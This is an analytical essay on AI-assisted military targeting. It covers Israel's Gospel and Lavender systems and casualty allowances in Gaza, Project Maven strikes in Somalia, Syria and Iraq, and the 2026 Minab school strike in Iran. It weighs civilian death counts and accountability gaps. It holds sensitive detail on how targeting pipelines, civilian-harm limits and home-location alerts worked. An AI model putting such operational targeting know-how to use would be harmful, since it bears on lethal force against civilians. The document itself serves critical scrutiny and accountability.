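An alert can also be out of date by the time of the strike. One source in +972 Magazine's investigation, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), said that the army had often attacked a house when the target was not there: "The result is that you killed a family for no reason." Kingsley reports a strike in November 2023 on a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, whom officers had last located seven hours earlier. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

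The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets, including the homes of suspected fighters. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* quotes him and draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One, who had worked in the military's target centre, said that his superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another said that a person checked each target but did not need to spend long on it.

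A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the system's data was flawed. Analysts had discarded intelligence that they judged not to be a target, so the software had no examples of what to reject. The institute's vice president hoped that Israel had since corrected this.

The military said that by 10 November 2023 it had struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it struck at most about 120 a day. No published figure shows how many of the 15,000 came from the Gospel. Half of the 2,687 targets struck in the first five days were what the military calls power targets, mainly high-rises and public buildings, rather than fighters' homes. Officers who had worked on such targets in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that the aim was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. If that was the purpose,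 no casualty allowance could make the attacks lawful, because the harm would not be incidental. The air force's chief of staff said that every one of these attacks had a legitimate military target.

### The strike on Ibrahim Biari

The limit of 20 did not apply to strikes on senior commanders. Four officers involved in selecting targets told Kingsley that senior generals or political leaders occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them named Ibrahim Biari, the commander of Hamas's central Jabalia battalion, as one of the targets. Israel regarded him as a leader of the 7 October attack.

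Israeli intelligence could not find Biari at first. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that engineers in Unit 8200 had added AI to an audio tool that analysed his phone calls and gave an approximate location. On 31 October 2023 the air force bombed that part of the Jabalia refugee camp. Munitions experts told The Guardian that the air force had used 2,000-pound bunker-buster bombs.

Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian harm, concluded that the strike killed at least 126 civilians, including 69 children. Its assessment, last updated in March 2025, gives a range of 126 to 143 (Airwars, 2023). Airwars found names for at least 116 of the dead, mostly from relatives' posts and news reports. Where a source said only that "children" had died, it counted two. It left out 120 people whom Hamas officials had reported missing. The civilian status of a few of the dead is uncertain.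 For example, a video of one man named by relatives showed him armed and in combat gear. Airwars found no sign of a warning.

The military said it had killed Biari and scores of other fighters. Hamas denied that any of its leaders was in the camp, according to a CNN report quoted in the blog post *IDF strikes refugee camp*. A military spokesman, Richard Hecht, acknowledged that Israel had known civilians were present and called their deaths a "tragedy of war". Other spokesmen said buildings fell because Hamas's tunnels collapsed beneath them, which the military had not intended.

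That explanation is hard to reconcile with the officers' account, in which commanders approved the strike expecting more than 100 civilian deaths. If most people died in a collapse that nobody foresaw, the estimate must have been much lower. The file with the estimate would show which is true, but the military has not published it. In another case, Dawn reported that B., one of the sources on Lavender, told +972 Magazine that before a strike on the commander of the Shuja'iya battalion in December 2023 "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians".

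The audio tool helped locate Biari, but it did not set the number of civilian deaths allowed in the strike on him. An approximate location can lead planners to bomb a wider area, though no public evidence shows that this happened in Jabalia.

### What an allowance permits

If officers approve 100 targets, each with an allowance of 15 civilian deaths, they may approve strikes expected to kill a maximum of 1,500 civilians. The expected toll would be lower if some of the men are alone and others live with three or four relatives. If the estimates average four civilian deaths per target, the expected toll is 400.

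The ceiling applies to estimated civilian deaths, so the actual toll can exceed it. The strike on the Malaka house could have been approved with an estimate of four and then added 42 deaths to the toll. The ceiling also doesn't count men wrongly listed as fighters. At the error rate officers reported for Lavender, 10 of the 100 targets would be such men, and striking their homes would bring no military advantage to weigh against their families' deaths.

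The short-lived daily cap of 500 civilians would have been much stricter. At 430 targets a day, it would have allowed an average of just over one civilian per target. Many targets were presumably empty, so the air force might have kept up its pace under the cap, but it could not have struck many houses full of people.

A fixed allowance also differs from the proportionality test, because the advantage of killing a junior fighter varies from one attack to the next. Killing a man about to fire a rocket gives the attacker a greater advantage than killing a guard of the same rank asleep at home, but an allowance set by rank is the same for both. It also does not distinguish between a strike expected to kill two civilians and one expected to kill 19.

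Much therefore depends on whether officers still judged each attack when the estimate was below the limit. One security official told +972 Magazine that in earlier operations an attack on a house marked "Collateral Damage 5", meaning five or fewer expected deaths, would not always be approved. Another source described the same marking as permission to strike every target in the category, which would mean that the number had replaced case-by-case judgement.

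The second reading comes close to treating civilians as expendable, a term from Opotow's definition of moral exclusion. The first 20 expected deaths might make no difference to the decision, though civilians would not be wholly outside consideration, since a 21st would still send the request to a higher officer. One of +972 Magazine's sources compared the bombing of homes to Palestinian militants bombing Israeli soldiers' family homes when the soldiers came back to sleep there at the weekend.

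### The military's account and the case for limits

In its April 2024 reply to the Lavender reports, the Israeli military said that its procedures require it to assess the expected advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, and that it does not make these assessments by category. It also said that it does not strike when the expected harm would be excessive (Fortune, 2024). It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

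The military later acknowledged to Kingsley that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its methods were lawful. It cited the scale of Hamas's attack, the tunnels and Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians. These factors matter legally because a greater threat can increase the military advantage of a strike. They do not explain why the same limit on civilian deaths should apply to commanders in the field and to low-ranking men at home with their families.

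Limits can also be defended without relying on the military's account. A commander without a limit can persuade himself that almost any target justifies the harm, particularly in the days after a massacre. With a limit, he has to ask someone else before exceeding it, and headquarters can lower it overnight for the whole force, as Israel's did on 5 November. A written limit also leaves a record. Kingsley could report the hour of the 7 October order and the number in it, but a general change of attitude among officers would have been much harder to document.

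This defence works best for low limits, since few strikes on ordinary houses would exceed a limit of 20 and go to a higher officer. The record's value also depends on somebody comparing the estimated deaths with the actual deaths, which the military rarely did.

### Deaths in the intelligence database

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, reports figures from a database in which Israeli military intelligence listed 47,653 people it considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, military intelligence had marked 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in total. Gaza's health ministry put the overall death toll at 53,000 at the time. The journalists counted everyone who died other than those 8,900 as a civilian, which gave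 83%.

The method has an advantage over the military's earlier counts. A source said intelligence officers attached a specific piece of evidence to each death they marked as certain. The earlier totals relied largely on commanders' reports, and another source said people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death".

But the list shows only how many named members had died, so it misses other fighters. Mohr (2025), in *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data*, sets out five objections by Salo Aizenberg of HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog. Three of them are that the count leaves out members of smaller armed groups, recruits who joined during the war, and men whose bodies nobody identified. These objections are sound, and +972 Magazine's own sources said the true number of dead militants was probably higher. The Forward's *There’s a shocking new report on civilian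 deaths in Gaza* points out that this admission came far down in the article.

Aizenberg's fourth objection is that the count treats members of Hamas's political wing as civilians. Under the law they usually are civilians, unless they also direct fighters or take part in the fighting. The fifth is that the health ministry's toll includes natural deaths and people killed by Hamas. Excluding those deaths would reduce the total, but The Forward also cites research in the medical journal The Lancet suggesting that the true toll could be as much as 40% higher.

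HonestReporting estimates that about 25,000 fighters and 36,000 civilians were killed, based on a later total of 70,000 deaths. The Algemeiner's *Debunked Hamas Casualty Figures and Their Impact on Reporting* (2026) repeats these numbers but attributes them to a total of 54,000 deaths, which would leave only 29,000 civilians. The table shows how much the result depends on the number of fighters.

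| Basis for the estimate | Fighters killed | All deaths counted | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named members, certain deaths only | 7,330 | 53,000 | 86% |
| Named members, certain and probable deaths | 8,900 | 53,000 | 83% |
| Israel's public claim of January 2025 | 20,000 | 53,000 | 62% |
| HonestReporting's estimate | 25,000 | 61,000 | 59% |

The words "at least" in the 83% headline are therefore too strong. Civilians are still a majority in every row, including the one based on the critics' figures. The military did not dispute the data in its first reply, to +972 Magazine, but told The Guardian three weeks later that the figures were incorrect. It confirmed that the database exists. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from ACLED, an independent conflict monitor, for a later period, the renewed offensive from March 2025.

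None of these figures shows how officers used their allowances. The database implies about five other deaths for each named fighter, well below the allowances of 15 or 20, but the death toll also includes people killed in ground fighting and in strikes not aimed at a particular man.

### What the software changed and what the orders changed

Software increased the number of targets, and the orders increased the number of civilian deaths that officers could accept for each one. These effects multiply. For example, a hypothetical air force that strikes 10 targets a day with a limit of five civilian deaths per target could accept up to 50 deaths a day. Software that finds 100 targets a day would raise that maximum to 500, and raising the limit to 20 without the software would raise it to 200. Doing both would raise it to 2,000, an increase that cannot be divided neatly between the software and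 the higher limit.

The timing suggests that the orders raising the limit had an effect before Lavender did. The limit rose on the afternoon of 7 October, about two weeks before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists for general use. In the first days, the air force was largely striking targets that analysts had vetted before the war. The new limit therefore allowed those strikes to kill many more civilians than earlier rules had, even when people had researched the target by hand.

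Software became more important as that bank of targets ran out, which 11 officers and officials said happened within days. But Israel already had the Gospel in the 2021 war, and +972 Magazine's sources said the air force still ran out of valuable targets after about 10 days. In 2023 there were far more targets for the software to find because the high command had made every Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighter a target, along with small ammunition stores and money changers.

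The home-location tool depended on the orders even more directly. An alert that a man had joined his family was a reason to attack only if officers were allowed to kill the family too. If the limit had been zero civilian deaths, officers who received that alert would have had to wait until he left.

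## Project Maven in Somalia, Syria and Iraq, and who was counted as harmed

In December 2017, almost six years before the war in Gaza, the United States began using AI to analyse drone video in combat zones under a programme called Project Maven. Journalists have learned a good deal about how the programme developed and what its users thought of it. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved the software, so its effect on civilians is much harder to establish.

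### From drone video to a targeting display

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Maven in April 2017. Experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem where lives were not at stake, according to Allen (2017). The Pentagon chose drone video because a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone recorded. Much of their work was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

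Maven's engineers automated this with object detection. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the software learned from them to mark similar objects in new footage. A detection means that something in the picture looks like a person or a vehicle, but it doesn't show whether the person is a fighter. Allen warned, however, that drone footage could also help determine whether somebody was taking part in the fighting, and therefore whether attacking him was lawful. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in a book extract, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects.

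In 2018 Cukor began looking for a single display to replace the separate programs in which analysts viewed detections. Google, an early contractor, did not renew its contract, and Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says Cukor's idea was that an operator would click on a white dot on a digital map, take its coordinates and target it. The system now merges about 179 data feeds, including satellite imagery and intercepted signals, so an error in any of them can reach the map even if the object detection works perfectly.

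The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing the display for targeting in 2020. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the corps used the display to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, including 267 on its busiest day. American forces have also used the system in the 2026 war with Iran.

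Maven's first users in December 2017 were analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Manson found that Maven also reached Baledogle, an air base in Somalia used by American special forces, that month. As late as March 2026, Airwars was describing Ukraine in 2022 as Maven's first major deployment. Manson's reporting therefore raised questions about strikes in the several years before 2022.

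### Patterns of behaviour and the counting of men

American drone crews were already attacking people whose names they did not know. In what the military calls a signature strike, analysts infer from a pattern of behaviour that someone is hostile. Talbert and Wolfendale's *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* cites the Pentagon's 2016 law of war manual, which lists possible evidence that a person belongs to an armed group, such as using the group's safe houses or travelling with its members in remote places.

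A hired driver or a man who accepted a lift might also travel with members of an armed group. The Nation's *Death From Above* describes a strike in Somalia that killed three men driving through a rural area with a suspected member of al-Shabaab, the Islamist group the United States is fighting there. Amnesty International concluded that the three were civilians. One worked for Hormuud, the country's largest telecoms company.

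Assumptions about men also affected how the dead were counted. In May 2012 the New York Times journalists Jo Becker and Scott Shane, citing several administration officials, reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. In 2016 the government denied that it treated every such man near a target as a combatant. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, nevertheless said in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) that the United States had used "military age male" as a criterion in the past.

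If a strike killed one known commander and four unidentified men, under the reported rule the military would record five dead combatants and no civilians. The rule reverses the legal presumption of civilian status, and it would leave the military little reason to gather evidence about the four men.

The rule would not explain every undercount. On 1 April 2018, an American strike near the Somali town of El Buur killed a woman and a child. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, according to The Intercept (2019). A year later, AFRICOM admitted the two deaths, its first confirmed civilian casualties in Somalia. The Intercept (2023) found that the task force had mistaken the woman and child for one adult man and never knew how many people it had killed. Relatives said they had received no compensation or apology. The strike came four months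 after Maven reached Somalia, but no public record shows whether the software played any part.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by the journalist Namir Shabibi into Maven's early use (Shabibi, 2026). It used Airwars' data to compare alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. The investigation's figures in the table are taken second-hand from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from the first two.

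| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Shabibi concluded that there was no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but does not claim that it caused the increase in civilian deaths. The Pentagon so rarely discloses the use of AI that Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), is accurate about the timing, but readers could easily infer that AI was the cause.

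Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. More frequent strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is statistically weak. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with at least 31 of the 153 later ones. If the underlying share had not changed, chance would produce a gap of that size roughly a quarter of the time.

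The rules for strikes had also loosened before Maven arrived. In March 2017, President Donald Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", where commanders no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that under the looser standards the military might count more dead civilians as combatants. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who headed American special operations in Africa at the time, told Amnesty International that he understood the change to permit attacks on any man of military age seen with known al-Shabaab members in certain areas. AFRICOM disputed this.

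Amnesty counted 34 American strikes in the last nine months of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. The increase therefore began before anyone in Somalia had used Maven. The "before" period in Shabibi's comparison also includes about nine months under the looser rules, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the software.

The operators' reaction to Maven is another reason to doubt that it drove the increase. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were wrong. Maven therefore cannot have influenced strikes in Somalia for part of the two years after December 2017.

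The death counts are uncertain too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019 and estimated that 10 to 58 civilians had been killed since 2007. When Airwars took over the work, it raised that estimate to between 71 and 139. A later Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives 91 to 167 deaths, counting only declared or likely American actions with reasonably good sourcing. The two periods in Shabibi's comparison have a combined minimum of 104 deaths, which is more than the page's minimum of 91 for the whole campaign. The comparison therefore probably includes allegations with weaker sourcing, unless Airwars has since revised its figures.

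Looser rules are the better-supported explanation for most of the rise. Maven may have contributed later, since finding more targets was one of its purposes, but nobody outside the military knows how many strikes in Somalia began with one of its detections.

### The claim that AI spares civilians

Supporters of military AI argue that it will prevent human mistakes. In *Warriors and War Algorithms*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Thorne (2020) argues that software can help forces identify targets and predict harm to civilians more accurately. Thorne, an air force officer, cites the experience of Lucas Kunce, a Marine who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Kunce's team killed a civilian holding a shoe because they thought he was throwing a grenade at them.

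There is plenty of evidence of this kind of human error. In a Pentagon archive of the air war against Islamic State, The New York Times found that a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, followed a report of a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. The object was a child, who died in the strike. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after operators had followed the wrong white Toyota for hours. The air force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Video showed at least one child near the site minutes before the strike.

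Nobody used Maven in the Kabul strike. One member of the Maven team has said the ten people killed would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Software might have flagged the child in time. But the mistake about the car was one of interpretation, and a program that correctly labelled it "vehicle" would not have corrected the belief that its driver was a terrorist.

The best direct evidence for Maven comes from a live American raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes that every human screener had missed. But Manson reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long after the military deployed it in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book. False detections are harmless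 if people reject them, but checking them takes time.

None of this evidence compares civilian deaths with and without the software. Greater accuracy might not reduce total civilian deaths if the software also leads to more strikes. In a hypothetical case, better detection cuts civilian deaths from 30 to 20 per 100 strikes, but faster targeting raises the number of strikes from 100 to 300. Civilian deaths would then double from 30 to 60. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. That may be true, but the Pentagon has not published the strike data needed to test it.

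### Barakat's van

Spotting what people miss can also lead to an attack on civilians. One night in October 2019, a 35-year-old Syrian farm labourer called Barakat and two friends were travelling home through the village of Barisha after working at an olive press. About 300 metres away, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of the surveillance was trained on the compound.

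Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the men's vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blowing off Barakat's right arm and partly disabling his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. According to NPR, the American radio network, the military maintained that the vehicle had ignored warning shots and that the crew had treated it as hostile. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results.

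On the available evidence, Maven made no technical error, since there was a vehicle on the road. People made the decisive judgement, during a dangerous raid, that the men in it were a threat. But without Maven's detection, the commander might never have had to decide. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, with Manson's book, so when Barakat told his story he could not ask what the software had shown the commander.

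### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack that killed three of its soldiers in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a 20-year-old construction student called Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi heard noise overhead and stepped outside. A missile hit a parked car beside him and killed him. His brother Anmar, a nurse, told Airwars that the family took two days to gather his remains.

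Later that month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets for those strikes, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). She stressed that Maven helped find possible targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI. In trials, a separate recommendation engine had often done worse than people at proposing an order of attack or a weapon.

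The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi. In late 2024 it reported that two civilian deaths that night were "more likely than not", and in July 2025 it confirmed the death of one man. In between, his family received a two-line letter of condolence. Anmar said they had received no payment from the United States.

Airwars found one source that listed al-Rawi among the "martyrs" of a militia brigade. Most sources, including people its researchers interviewed, said he belonged to no armed group.

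When Airwars and The Independent asked CENTCOM about AI, it said that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting process. It then said that it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) treats these answers as an apparent contradiction. Both could be true if investigators reviewed a file that didn't record whether AI was used. In that case, al-Rawi's family could learn almost nothing from the "no indication" finding.

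CENTCOM also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm. The car may have been a lawful target, and al-Rawi may have walked into the path of a missile already on its way. Nobody has shown that Maven made a mistake in this strike, or even that it selected the car. In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Dorsey said CENTCOM's answer implied that the military was not keeping records of its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind a strike.

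### Why an assessment can miss an AI error

A civilian harm assessment usually starts with an allegation. Officials check it against strike records and video, then decide whether the force probably killed or injured civilians. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments and says that none examined the technology used in choosing the target.

Suppose Maven marks a water tanker as a rocket launcher, a tired analyst agrees, a commander approves the strike, and the strike kills the driver. If the file contains only the analyst's entry, "launcher", the assessors may establish that the vehicle was a tanker, conclude that the analyst misidentified it, and recommend better training for analysts. Meanwhile, the same model keeps marking tankers as launchers at other bases, and nobody connects the incidents.

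To find the error, the assessors would need the original detection, the version of the model, the image the analyst saw and a record of any further checks. They would also need records of strikes that went well, because failures alone cannot show whether analysts make more mistakes with Maven or without it. Because these records are missing, the Pentagon also cannot prove that AI protects civilians.

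Some of this record-keeping looks feasible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. It is unclear whether that disclosure stays with the intelligence until it reaches the strike file.

*US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025, and that it had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) found that the US military had not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

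### Precision and honest mistakes

Talbert and Wolfendale argue that talk of precision makes it easier to deny responsibility for deaths like these. If some civilian deaths are inevitable in war, those that occur when a careful force uses precise weapons look like accidents nobody could have prevented. Officials can express regret without accepting blame. Each person in the chain also has only some of the information. The pilot trusts the target list, the analyst trusts the feed, and everyone can honestly say they did not expect to kill a civilian.

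Talbert and Wolfendale hold that people can be to blame even when they acted on an honest belief. They ask whether the people involved made enough effort to find out whom they were about to hit, and whether the institution left known faults in place. They cite the political scientist Neta Crawford, who observed that civilian deaths rose and fell as American rules of engagement changed. If changing the rules can reduce the deaths, they are not simply inevitable. Talbert and Wolfendale propose that the military show foreign civilians at least the level of concern it would consider appropriate if an enemy's operations endangered American civilians.

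One reply comes from the philosophers John Doris and Dominic Murphy, who argue that military training and combat can impair moral judgement so badly that it is unfair to blame individuals even for atrocities. Talbert and Wolfendale answer that a victim can reasonably resent being treated with disregard, whatever caused the perpetrator to feel it. The reply also applies much better to individual soldiers than to the Pentagon, whose officials write procedures far from combat and have years to correct them.

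In the military's defence, its talk of precision also gives critics a standard to hold it to. When a force boasts of accurate strikes, people can ask why it killed a student outside his home, and journalists were able to ask this because Moore had spoken publicly about AI. Talbert and Wolfendale's conclusion that "few if any" drone deaths are honest mistakes also seems too strong for a case like al-Rawi's. If he stepped outside seconds before the impact, the crew may have had no chance to save him. But that would not excuse the military for being unable to establish, two years later, whether AI had helped to choose the car.

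## The strike on the Minab school in February 2026

By 2026 Maven was past the experimental stage, when a few special operators could disconnect it. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using Maven to help choose them. That morning at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. More than 150 people died, most of them children.

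The school building had once belonged to a military base, and an American database still listed it as part of the base. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation have said that over-reliance on AI also contributed to the strike, but the Pentagon has not published the investigation.

### The missile and the dead

The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Satellite images from about 15 minutes earlier show no damage. ProPublica reports that Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public images and video, authenticated footage of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. Iranian state media later showed Tomahawk fragments from the site, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have the missile. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the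 Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) says two Tomahawks hit the school. But a July reconstruction by the Associated Press, carried by 95.5 WSB as *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), lists the number of munitions as still unknown.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180:

- 156 is the final count of the Minab prosecutor, as Crust News reports it. It consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.
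- 157, including 123 children, is the count of independent investigators, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.
- 165 is the figure in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, from March.
- 168 is the figure from Iranian state media, according to The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). In March, Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, said that more than 168 had died, UN News (2026) reported.
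- More than 175 is the figure Iranian officials gave to Reuters, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.
- About 180 is the figure in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), from May.

The two lowest figures are probably the most accurate, since they break the dead down by category. The UN mission also seems to have moved towards them. In September it said that at least 178 civilians had died in Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd the same day. It attributed 22 of those deaths to Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. Early accounts may also have been wrong about how many of the children were girls. Many called Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, and Hossain said in March that the vast majority of the victims were girls, but the prosecutor's count includes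 73 boys and 47 girls. In July there was still no complete public list of the dead.

### An out-of-date record

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The building was inside the installation's perimeter until some time between 2013 and 2016, when a wall went up between them. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to date the separation to the same years. It found that the building had not always been a school, but could not establish when the school opened.

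US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, took its coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the building as part of the compound. The record was therefore some nine to 13 years out of date about the wall. It had also failed to reflect the presence of pupils for an unknown number of years.

Several ordinary checks could have exposed the mistake. Recent satellite images would have shown the wall, and surveillance on a school morning would probably have shown children arriving. Archived copies of the school's official website show that the school was next to the compound. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military also missed a note that identified the building as a school. Any of these would have raised doubt about the target, and when there is such doubt, the law presumes that a building is civilian.

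Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told Congress in May that the case was "complex" because the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base. An active base is a lawful target, and its closeness makes the false entry easier to understand, but being near a base does not make a separate building behind a wall a military objective. If the planners thought the school was a barracks or an office, they presumably expected no children to die, so the false entry would also have kept the pupils out of the proportionality assessment.

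### A thousand targets in a day

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, more than twice the daily rate of Israel's first five weeks in Gaza. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The military was running Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, inside Maven to help with this work. Language models can search and summarise intelligence reports much faster than human staff can. Cooper said that American forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans approved the strikes, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

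None of this establishes that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. When journalists asked in March whether AI had played a role, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred them to CENTCOM, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

The pace of the strikes does not show how much time analysts had for each target. Planners can prepare the targets for the first day of a war long in advance, and the United States and Israel chose the date of this one. If rechecking a target took two hours, 50 analysts could have rechecked all 1,000 in a working week. The school was also a fixed building, so planners did not need to strike quickly before the target moved. Time pressure is a better explanation if software added hundreds of targets shortly before the attack, but the Pentagon has not published when the school was added to the list or last reviewed.

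### Competing accounts of the cause

In the earliest account, from March, an official and another person briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to coordinates based on outdated data and gave AI no role. Armed forces made such mistakes long before they had AI targeting software. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on maps and databases that did not show where the embassy was.

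In July, CNN published a more damaging account, in which three sources said that commanders had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says these alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If so, the software correctly flagged the intelligence as old, and commanders proceeded despite the warnings.

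In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. According to a summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the officials named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. The headline blames only AI, which the summary lists last of the four causes. The staffing cuts included the Pentagon's office for preventing civilian casualties, which had lost 90% of its staff, according to an official WHYY quoted.

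These accounts are compatible, because an understaffed team that is used to trusting its software can ignore a platform's warning that a database is out of date. It is unclear what the officials meant by over-reliance. Analysts may have assumed that anything on Maven's display had already been checked, which would be automation bias. Or commanders may have decided that software could replace analysts who used to spend hours on each target. Erfan favours the second explanation in his commentary, but he is a partisan writer describing another outlet's work. Automation bias would call for training and a better display, while commanders who had replaced their analysts would need to hire them back.

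The sources also have an interest in who is blamed. Blaming AI can shift some of the blame from the commanders who chose to use it, while blaming the database shifts responsibility to the Defense Intelligence Agency. When Bloomberg asked the agency about the database's flaws and its delayed replacement, a spokesperson did not address them directly and instead described its analysts' work as thorough.

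The UN's fact-finding mission examined the same failures and reached a harsher conclusion. According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission found that the United States had aimed at the school building, had failed to verify what it was, and had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". It rejected the explanation that the missile had been meant for the base and hit the school by accident. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

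Recklessness is different from wanting to kill children, and nobody has produced evidence that any American officer knew the building was a school. An officer who just trusted the database did not exclude anyone from moral concern. But if CNN's sources are right, some commanders knew that the intelligence was old and that this made mistakes likely, and still preferred to save time. That is closer to moral exclusion, at least in the mild form that Opotow called technical orientation. It is hard to imagine the same commanders accepting a ten-year-old record for a building in a town where American families lived.

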